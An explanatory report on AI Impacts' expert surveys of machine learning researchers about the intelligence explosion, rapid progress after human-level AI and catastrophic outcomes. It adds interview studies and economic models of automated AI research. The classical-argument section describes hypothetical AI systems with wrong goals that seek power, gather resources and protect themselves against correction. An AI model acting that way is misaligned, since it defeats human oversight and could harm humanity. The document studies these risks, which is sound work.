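# What surveyed machine learning researchers think of the intelligence explosion, rapid progress after human-level AI, and catastrophic outcomes

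## The argument and the surveys that asked about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, so that progress speeds up sharply. It is an intermediate step in a long-standing argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals about the argument's main claims. It ran the survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' page on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. The press most often quotes the figure on extinction, but ESPAI also asks about the earlier claims, and a researcher can accept one claim and reject the next.

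### Good's intelligence explosion

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" appeared in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*, and bibliographies date it to 1965 or 1966. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

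Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But his proviso that the machine be docile reflects a worry that later writers developed into an argument that such machines could cause catastrophe.

ESPAI respondents read a different version of the argument, which AI Impacts reprints in full in its report on the second round, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Good wrote about the intelligence of machines and gave no speed or deadline, whereas the survey's version concerns the pace of technology as a whole. A researcher could therefore agree with Good and still think the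 survey's argument is probably wrong. For example, they might expect machines to surpass every human thinker soon after taking over AI research, but also expect factories, clinical trials and slow experiments to hold technology to three times its present pace.

### The classical argument, step by step

Good supplied the first half of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to develop the second half, which explains why people might fail to control what they had built. Authors divide the argument up differently, but the core of it fits into five steps:

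1. Human-level AI arrives. Machines become able to do whatever people can do, including research.
2. AI then speeds up AI research. Machines do the work of improving machines, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
3. Machines far better than humans follow soon, within months or a few years.
4. Their goals are not what people want, and they seek power. A system with slightly wrong goals has reason to protect itself and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.
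5. The result is catastrophe: people die out, or permanently lose control over their future.

Steps 2 and 3 are about speed, which matters because of step 4. If machines improved slowly, people would have years to notice and correct bad goals, while a fast explosion would leave them much less time. But someone with low confidence in the explosion (step 2) can still expect a catastrophe (step 5) if they think machines will eventually surpass people before anyone has found a way to give machines the right goals.

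ESPAI has at least one question for each step. For step 1, it asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Step 2 has two questions. The argument question presents the feedback loop described above and asks how likely it is that the argument is broadly correct. The acceleration question leaves out the mechanism and asks for the chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level AI. For step 3, the superiority question asks for the chance that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions by the same two deadlines. For step 4, respondents read a passage in which Russell argues that a capable system with an imperfect objective will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. They then rate how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on it today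 and how hard it is. The long-run impact question and the extinction questions cover step 5. In the long-run impact question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts added the extinction questions in 2022.

Most of these questions assume that the earlier steps have happened. The acceleration, superiority and long-run impact questions tell respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, so a person who expects it in three centuries can still give a high chance of rapid progress afterwards. The argument question is also conditional. The extinction questions don't make this assumption. They ask about "future AI advances" or about a failure to control future systems, so an answer has to combine the chance that AI gets that far with the chance that it then goes badly. The questions on Russell's passage don't ask for a probability,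 and someone can call the problem very important while thinking it 95% likely that engineers will solve it. For these reasons, nobody can multiply the survey's answers together to get the field's probability of catastrophe.

### What counts as human-level AI

The surveys' term for step 1 is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reprints the definition, which has stayed the same from round to round. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. They are also to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a hospital that kept its human surgeons because patients liked them would not count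 against HLMI. When AI Impacts asks for dates, it also tells respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

This definition is hard to meet, because HLMI would not arrive while people still did even one ordinary task better or more cheaply. The same questionnaire includes wiring a house as a task, and a machine that could do all of AI research but could not wire a house would not qualify. The definition is less demanding than Good's in another respect, since HLMI only has to beat human workers, while Good's machine has to far surpass the cleverest person alive.

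The difference matters for steps 2 and 3. The feedback loop needs machines that can do AI research, and those could arrive well before machines that can do everything. The acceleration question, however, concerns progress after HLMI. A respondent who expects the explosion to come first and to produce HLMI has no obvious way to answer, because the speed-up would already have happened. Such a person might give a high figure because progress will be fast, or a low one because it will not become ten times faster again. How many respondents reason this way is unknown, but a low answer on the two-year deadline does not prove that a researcher expects a slow transition.

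The questionnaire also covers full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two seem to describe almost the same event. The year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI an even chance moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

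### The four rounds

Grace led all four rounds with a changing group of co-authors, as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. For each round, the team listed people who had published at chosen venues in the previous year, looked for their email addresses and invited them. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML. From 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). This brought in many more people, and Grace and colleagues report that authors from the new venues answered much as authors from the old ones did.

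| Round | Dates | Venues and year of publication | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML (2015) | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (2021) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six venues (2022) | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% of those that arrived |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Six venues (2023) | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% |

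The 2016 figures come from the paper on that round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). In 2022 the team randomly divided the authors between ESPAI and another group's survey, so it sent only about 4,271 invitations even though it drew on two very large conferences. For 2023 it found addresses for 92% of the authors it had listed.

That year AI Impacts also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team offered payment to one of two random groups of 1,003 addresses and compared the response rates. It then offered everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. AI Impacts dates this pilot to 11 October, whereas the journal paper gives 5 October as the survey's opening date, but the discrepancy does not affect the results.

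The response rates in the table do not all measure the same thing. The 15% for 2023 leaves out 1,607 messages that bounced; including them lowers the rate to about 14%. It also counts everyone who answered at least one question, although 95% of them finished. The 2024 figure needs more caution because the team invited some people by mistake. Portfolio reports that removing them cut the sample from 2,052 to 1,580. The 10% rate is therefore for a mailing list that included an unstated number of people outside the target group, and the rate among the intended recipients may have been higher or lower. Still, the rate has fallen in every round. At 10%, the answers could misrepresent the field if people with strong views on AI risk were more or less willing to reply than others. Grace and colleagues looked for such bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

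Portfolio and the Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, date the publication of the 2024 survey to September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers answered it. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which does not fit AI Impacts' own count of 2,778 respondents for 2023. The 2024 survey is best read as showing what people who had published in 2023 thought at the end of 2024.

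Results from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys can be compared because, according to AI Impacts, almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the earlier two. A team led by Baobao Zhang ran a similar survey in 2019 but reworded many items, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts does not treat most of those data as directly comparable.

### Why so few people answer each question

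The full questionnaire is far too long for one sitting, so the survey software gives each person a random part of it. The headline sample size is therefore almost never the number of people who answered a particular question. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, of whom 2,704 answered the long-run impact question and 1,714 gave dates for HLMI. The first question on Russell's passage had 1,322 answers, and each of the three extinction questions had between 655 and 1,321. The questions on the intelligence explosion had fewer still. The argument question, on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, had 299 answers, from about one respondent in nine. The acceleration question had 298 and the superiority question 282.

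Because questions are assigned at random, the 299 respondents should resemble the full group apart from random error. If half of them choose some answer, the usual 95% margin is about 6 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for a question with 2,704 answers. When comparing two rounds with 300 answers each, a shift has to exceed roughly 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 2022 round had about a quarter as many respondents as the 2023 round, so small changes between those years on the explosion questions deserve little weight. These margins cover only random error among people who replied, not any bias caused by others not replying.

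Random assignment also prevents anyone from checking whether the researchers who found the feedback loop convincing were the same ones who expected a tenfold acceleration, because AI Impacts gave each person at most one of the three explosion questions. As a partial exception, in 2022 the team repeated the same questions to people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or in Zhang's, so that it could follow individuals over time.

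### Medians and means

AI Impacts usually reports both the median and the mean for questions that ask for a percentage. The median is the middle answer when all answers are put in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five researchers put the chance of some disaster at 0%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15%, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. Answers on catastrophic outcomes also include many small numbers and a minority of large ones, so their means are well above their medians.

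Neither figure is the correct one. The median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks, and a few extreme answers or misreadings of the question hardly change it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried researchers are. If the fifth researcher in the example had said 10% instead of 60%, the median would still be 5%. And because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% for years while opinion shifts, then jump to 10%.

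In the long-run impact question, each respondent's five probabilities must add up to 100%, so the five means do too, apart from rounding. The five medians don't have to, because each is the middle answer for a separate outcome, and in 2023 they added up to 75%. The medians therefore can't be read as shares of a single forecast.

Forecast dates call for a third method. A respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fits to them a gamma distribution, a type of curve that suits waiting times because it never goes below zero. It then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

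F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. F(t) averages probabilities rather than years, so one respondent who puts HLMI thousands of years away cannot delay the published date by centuries, as they could in a plain average of best guesses. The argument question needs no averaging, since it offers five bands of likelihood, from 0–20% to 81–100%, and its median is the band that contains the middle respondent.

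## Is the intelligence-explosion argument broadly correct?

The argument question is the only ESPAI question that sets out the case for an intelligence explosion and asks researchers to judge it. In the questionnaire AI Impacts used in 2022, respondents read that "some people have argued" that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI "will accelerate" technology as a whole, including the development of AI itself. In less than five years, this feedback loop "could" make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times). Respondents are then asked "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" and choose one of five answers: "quite unlikely" (0–20%), "unlikely" (21–40%), "about even chance" (41–60%), "likely" (61–80%) or "quite likely" (81–100%).

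Grace and colleagues reprint the same wording in their journal paper. The wording does not include the term "intelligence explosion", so respondents judged the claims above, not other ideas they associate with the term. AI Impacts let respondents skip the question but offered no "don't know" option. In the survey's introduction, it acknowledged that many of the questions were very uncertain and asked for best guesses.

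### The answers by year

The table shows the share of respondents who chose each band. AI Impacts published the 2016 and 2022 shares side by side and later published the 2023 shares. The respondent counts come from the preprint that Grace and colleagues released in January 2024. The last two rows are sums of the bands above them.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
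| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number answering | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| About even chance or higher | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Likely or quite likely | 29% | 33% | 29% |

It is unclear whether the team asked the question again in December 2024. AI Impacts says that round covered the pace of AI progress and the nature and impacts of advanced AI, but its description includes no result for this question. The most recent known answers are three years old.

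A chart in the appendix of the journal paper puts the percentages next to the wrong labels, with "quite likely" beside 0–20% and "quite unlikely" beside 81–100%. The questionnaire and both of AI Impacts' results pages pair them as in the table above.

More people answered this question in 2022 than in 2023, although the 2022 round was much smaller overall. The margin of random error is therefore about 5 percentage points for 2022 and about 6 for the other two rounds.

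The rounds also differ in which questions people had just answered. In 2023 nobody answered more than one of the three explosion questions, but many people must have answered two or three in the earlier rounds, because the questions together drew about 670 answers from 352 respondents in 2016 and about 1,100 from 738 in 2022. The argument question comes last of the three in the 2022 questionnaire, so some respondents had probably just estimated the chance of a tenfold speed-up before they judged an argument for one, and they may have chosen a band that fitted their estimate. The published shares do not separate these people from the rest, but AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2022 answers online. For that round, unlike for 2023, anyone could check whether the people who found the argument convincing also expected the speed-up.

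### A median close to the border

Grace and colleagues report a median of "even chance (41-60%)" for both 2022 and 2023, and describe the 2016 median as identical. The 2016 distribution only just supports this, because 49% of respondents chose one of the two lowest bands, which puts the middle respondent one percentage point inside "about even chance".

The 2016 median would have been "unlikely (21–40%)" if between two and five people had answered one band lower. The equivalent number is 7 to 11 people for 2023 and 13 to 19 for 2022. The 2016 question had 232 answers, so the median depends on the 116th and 117th, and the rounded percentages imply that between 112 and 115 people chose the two lowest bands. The count of 232 may also be slightly off. Grace and colleagues note that their 2016 numbers for the HLMI dates include answers that they would have removed when cleaning the data, and the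 same may be true here. A slightly different cleaning rule could therefore move the 2016 median onto the border or below it.

The band also hides where the median respondent stands within it. A common way to estimate a median from banded answers is to assume that the people in the middle band spread evenly across it:

estimated median = 40 + 20 × (50 − C) / f

C is the percentage of respondents below the middle band, f is the percentage in it, 40 is its lower edge and 20 is its width. For 2023, C is 47 and f is 24, so the estimate is 40 + 20 × 3/24 = 42.5%. The same calculation gives 40.9% for 2016 and 43.8% for 2022. The assumption that answers are spread evenly within the band is doubtful, because people who mean exactly 50% probably choose the label "about even chance". If everyone in the band meant 50%, the median would be 50% in all three rounds. The true median probably lies between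 the calculated estimate and 50%, so "about even" is a fair description only if it includes the low forties.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues call the results of the explosion questions "remarkably stable since 2016". The medians support that, but the shares choosing each answer changed. Between 2016 and 2022, "likely" gained nine percentage points, while "quite likely" and "quite unlikely" lost five each. If opinion had not changed, differences as large as those between 2016 and 2022 would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and differences as large as those between 2022 and 2023 about 27% of the time (chi-squared test). Some respondents in 2022 therefore probably did hold less extreme views than those in 2016. However, if each answer counts as the midpoint of its band (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), the average rating hardly moved, from 43% in 2016 to 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

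Opinion of the argument did not shift between 2022 and 2023, even though the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. This is consistent with the argument's wording, which concerns what happens once AI does the research, whenever that may be.

### What a rating measures

The wording of the question does not support reading a rating of 70% as a 70% chance of an intelligence explosion. That reading can either overstate or understate the chance a respondent would give.

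The argument starts from the condition that AI systems do nearly all research and development. A respondent can think that this will never happen and still call the argument "quite likely" to be correct, in the same way that someone can accept that a dam would flood a valley without expecting anyone to build the dam. The chance of an explosion by this route is the product of two probabilities:

P(explosion) = P(AI does nearly all R&D) × P(tenfold speed-up within five years, if it does)

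At best, the rating gives only the chance of an explosion if AI does nearly all research and development. A researcher who puts that chance at 70%, and the chance that AI will do nearly all research and development this century at 40%, would tick "likely" but give an explosion this century a probability of 28%. The question also has no date, so we can't tell what time period respondents had in mind.

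The survey's definition of human-level AI (HLMI) requires only that it be feasible, whereas the intelligence-explosion argument applies only once AI systems actually do the research. The 2022 questionnaire puts the HLMI definition, with its instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption, before the explosion questions. Some respondents may have applied that instruction to the argument and judged what would follow if AI *could* do the research.

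The word "could" in the conclusion matters at least as much. The argument is that improvements in AI *will* accelerate progress, but that the loop only *could* make progress more than ten times faster within five years. On a literal reading, a 15% chance of a tenfold speed-up makes this true. The researcher in the example above might therefore put the second factor at 15%, rate the argument "quite likely" to be correct, and believe that the chance of an explosion this century is 0.4 × 0.15, or 6%. Another respondent with the same view might read "could" as "probably would" and choose "quite unlikely". The survey does not distinguish these two people. The acceleration question is a better guide because it asks directly for the chance of a dramatic speed-up.

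Other features of the wording can make the ratings understate how much change respondents expect. Respondents give one rating to several claims: that AI will speed up technological progress, that it will speed up its own improvement, that the gain could exceed a factor of ten, and that this could take less than five years. Someone who expects the feedback loop to make technology advance six times faster over eight years expects unprecedented change, but should still choose a low band if they take the argument's numbers literally. It is also not entirely clear whether the five years are the time the loop needs to reach the tenfold pace or a period during which progress runs that fast before slowing again.

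The significance of these answers depends on how respondents understood "broadly correct". They may have disagreed about whether an argument with the right mechanism but the wrong numbers qualifies. AI Impacts intended the scale to measure how likely the argument is to be broadly correct, but respondents who thought half of the argument was true may well have picked the middle band for that reason. The middle band is also the obvious choice for people with no opinion. Optional text boxes after the explosion questions let respondents explain how they had interpreted the questions and what had influenced their answers, but the published percentages don't take those comments into account.

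Respondents also read only the case in favour of the loop, with none of the reasons researchers have to doubt it, such as that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. People often lean towards a claim when nobody mentions the objections to it, so this could have raised the ratings. But the introduction "some people have argued" puts some distance between the survey team and the argument, which could have made sceptical readers more critical. ESPAI can't show which effect was larger, because everyone who answered the question saw the same text. The team did randomise the wording of other questions. For HLMI dates, for example, it fixed the years for half the respondents and the probabilities for the other half, and the answers differed a great deal. In 2023 it also tested new versions of two other questions on randomly chosen respondents. A useful experiment would give some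 respondents the passage as it stands, some the passage with a counter-argument, and some a version with "would" in place of "could".

These weaknesses affect comparisons between years less than they affect the ratings in any one year, because the same ambiguities were present in every round. The ratings are reasonable evidence that these researchers' opinion of the argument did not change much between 2016 and 2023, but much weaker evidence of how probable they think an intelligence explosion is.

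### "53% of researchers"

The top three bands for 2023 add up to 53% (24% + 20% + 9%), but this does not show that 53% of researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely.

The middle band starts at 41%, not 50%. A respondent who puts the chance that the argument is correct at 43% belongs in that band and does not think it at least 50% likely. The share of respondents at 50% or above therefore depends on what the people in the middle band meant, which the survey did not record:

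| What people in the middle band meant | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below 50% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Spread evenly over the whole numbers from 41% to 60% | 41% | 45% | 42% |
| All at 50% or above | 51% | 54% | 53% |

The 2023 data therefore allow a figure of at most 53%. Neither this maximum nor the minimum is realistic, but many people in the band probably meant exactly 50%, so the share at 50% or above may be closer to 53% than to 42%. Those people would not count towards the share who think an explosion is *more* likely than not. That share is 41% for 2023 if answers are spread evenly across the band, and it falls towards 29% as more of the band means exactly 50%.

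The sentence also treats a rating of the argument as a forecast of the event. Respondents rated whether an argument with a condition and a "could" in it is broadly correct, and someone can confidently say yes while thinking there is only a small chance that an explosion ever happens. Grace and colleagues make nearly the same mistake in their caption to the results, in both the preprint and the journal paper. They write that since 2016 a majority has given at least an "about even chance" to a tenfold acceleration "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved". They keep the name of the middle band, so they do not claim 50%, but they present the rating as a forecast and start the five years at HLMI, which the argument does not mention.

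With random error alone, the true figure behind the 53% could be anywhere from about 47% to 59%. The 2023 survey therefore doesn't firmly establish even the weaker claim that most researchers gave the argument more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct.

In 2023, 53% of the 299 respondents put the chance that the intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct above 40%. This does not mean that most thought it likely to be correct, because the 53% includes the quarter or so who chose "about even chance". Counting that group with the lower bands instead, 71% chose "about even chance" or lower, so it is equally true that seven in ten respondents did not think the argument likely to be correct. More respondents chose one of the two lowest bands (47%) than one of the two highest (29%). AI Impacts avoids the misreading in its summary of the 2022 round by explaining that the 54% who answered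 "about even" or higher correspond to a probability above 40%.

Taking the three explosion questions together, Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but did give the possibility "substantial credence". Answers to the argument question support the second claim well, since 77% of respondents in 2023 and 80% in 2022 chose a band above 0–20%. They give less support to the first claim, because the median answer was "about even chance". The first claim rests mostly on the low chances that respondents gave to a dramatic speed-up, and to vastly superhuman machines, within two years of HLMI.

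## Where researchers disagree about the feedback loop

ESPAI's ratings of the intelligence-explosion argument do not show which part respondents doubted. Researchers could disagree about whether AI systems will do nearly all research and development (R&D), whether better AI would then speed up further AI research, or whether the speedup would exceed a factor of ten in less than five years.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the best record of their reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left one. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students),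 three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewer asked how they expected AI to accelerate AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion and which milestones would signal one.

These 25 people had probably thought about the feedback loop far more than a typical ESPAI respondent. The team found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The first author alone sorted the arguments into themes, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each person's position for the charts. The study is good evidence of which arguments researchers make, but not of how common each one is.

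### Will AI do nearly all research and development?

ESPAI asked some respondents when machines would be able to do four occupations, including "AI researcher", better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast for AI researcher moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that it was the only one of the four that respondents expected sooner than they had in 2016. Their chart ranks milestones by the size of the shift from 2022 to 2023, and places AI researcher between HLMI (13 years earlier) and FAOL (48 years earlier). But it groups AI researcher with the long-range milestones, on an axis that runs to about 2150, rather than with the tasks that respondents expected within roughly a decade.

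Respondents expected AI to do parts of the job much sooner. In 2023 they gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (adapt it by further training) without human help. Asking about occupations may lead respondents to give later dates, since they also put full automation of labor decades after high-level machine intelligence.

Since 2023 the companies have reported rapid change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026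 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported both figures, and it used its own models for the ratings behind the second.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute (computing power) used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. He guessed that the jump at the end of the chart came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

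Spending and lines of code measure how much people use AI, not how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues note that AI can do well on benchmarks without raising productivity in practice, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. They still think full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. Their tentative extrapolation of recent trends suggests that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Completing such projects would not amount to replacing the people who choose them, but mid-2028 is still far earlier than ESPAI's forecast for the occupation would suggest.

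In the interviews, the main objection at this step was about choosing projects. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said more specifically that the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One doctoral student argued that research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter enormously. The student said that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few, and that machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. A professor disagreed, describing much of AI research as an enormous search through design choices, which a system with enough compute could carry out and keep improving. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

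Some evidence since then favours the professor. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which its model Mythos Preview beat humans at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for its 2025 models. One interviewee at a large technology company had said this kind of judgement would be a sign that an explosion was getting closer, if it carried over to areas the model had not trained on. But choosing the next step in a project is easier to score than proposing a new line of research, so the student's objection still applies to the rare ideas that matter most.

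The companies also track only the automation of AI research, whereas the survey's argument starts from AI doing nearly all research and development. A company could automate its whole AI laboratory while people still ran drug trials and bred crops. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first fields automated, because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and would give AI companies a large competitive advantage. If they are right, the feedback loop within AI could start years before AI does nearly all research and development.

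### Why company and university researchers split

Interviewees at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics' views varied more, and several named obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Few in either group rejected the possibility outright. Field and colleagues count two participants who clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although they write elsewhere in the paper that all but one acknowledged it. Sixteen participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 did both.

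The participants offered several explanations for the split. People at the companies said they had seen earlier predictions of AI's limits fail repeatedly, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the feedback loop. Academics said that decades of broken promises in AI had made their culture sceptical, and that peer review rewards criticism. One doctoral student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics said that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

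The study does not show which group is right. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing systems before the public does, but they also work for firms that profit from belief in the feedback loop. With seven current employees and nine academics, the study cannot separate the effect of better information from that of self-interest.

The interviews also predate most of the rise in automation that the companies report. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that by April 2026, AI models generally outperformed people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though the models still solved few complex debugging problems. Some of the academics may have changed their minds since the interviews.

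### Does better AI speed up AI research?

The case for the loop starts from the number of automated researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. This gives a workforce of about 20 million, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ today. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones, but even if they cost a hundred times more, the workforce would be 200,000.

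More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries come first and because people duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues weigh the two forces with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, but fades if r is below 1, even with full automation.

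The values of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop dies out. The estimates may be too high because the data come from years when compute grew very quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more compute. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make the estimates too low.

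Full automation has not happened, so r does not show whether the feedback is strong enough today. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, tried to answer that question. They ask whether progress in AI could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. In their model it can if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

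They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from benchmark results. On that scale, the last quantity is about 6.5, so the remaining one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

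They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown any clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have taken about a ninefold gain. The authors also think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the feedback further below the 15% threshold.

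The threshold itself is less secure than the comparison suggests. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is one estimate among several that the authors list. The table applies their formula to two others, while keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
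| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest growth estimate, the 9% gain would already be enough to sustain an acceleration. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, as the 100-fold rise in OpenAI's coding share may indicate, the threshold rises again. The 9% is also an average over many models, and the authors think recent gains in capability have helped research more than earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck that might stop an acceleration, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid one.

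Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill co-authored both the calibration and the estimates of r.

Compute was the constraint interviewees named most often, in 11 of the 25 interviews, and five named data. However many automated researchers a company runs, they would have to share its chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

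The feedback loop depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, compute limits progress less. Researchers already make such predictions from very small models, but nobody knows how far they can be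 extrapolated.

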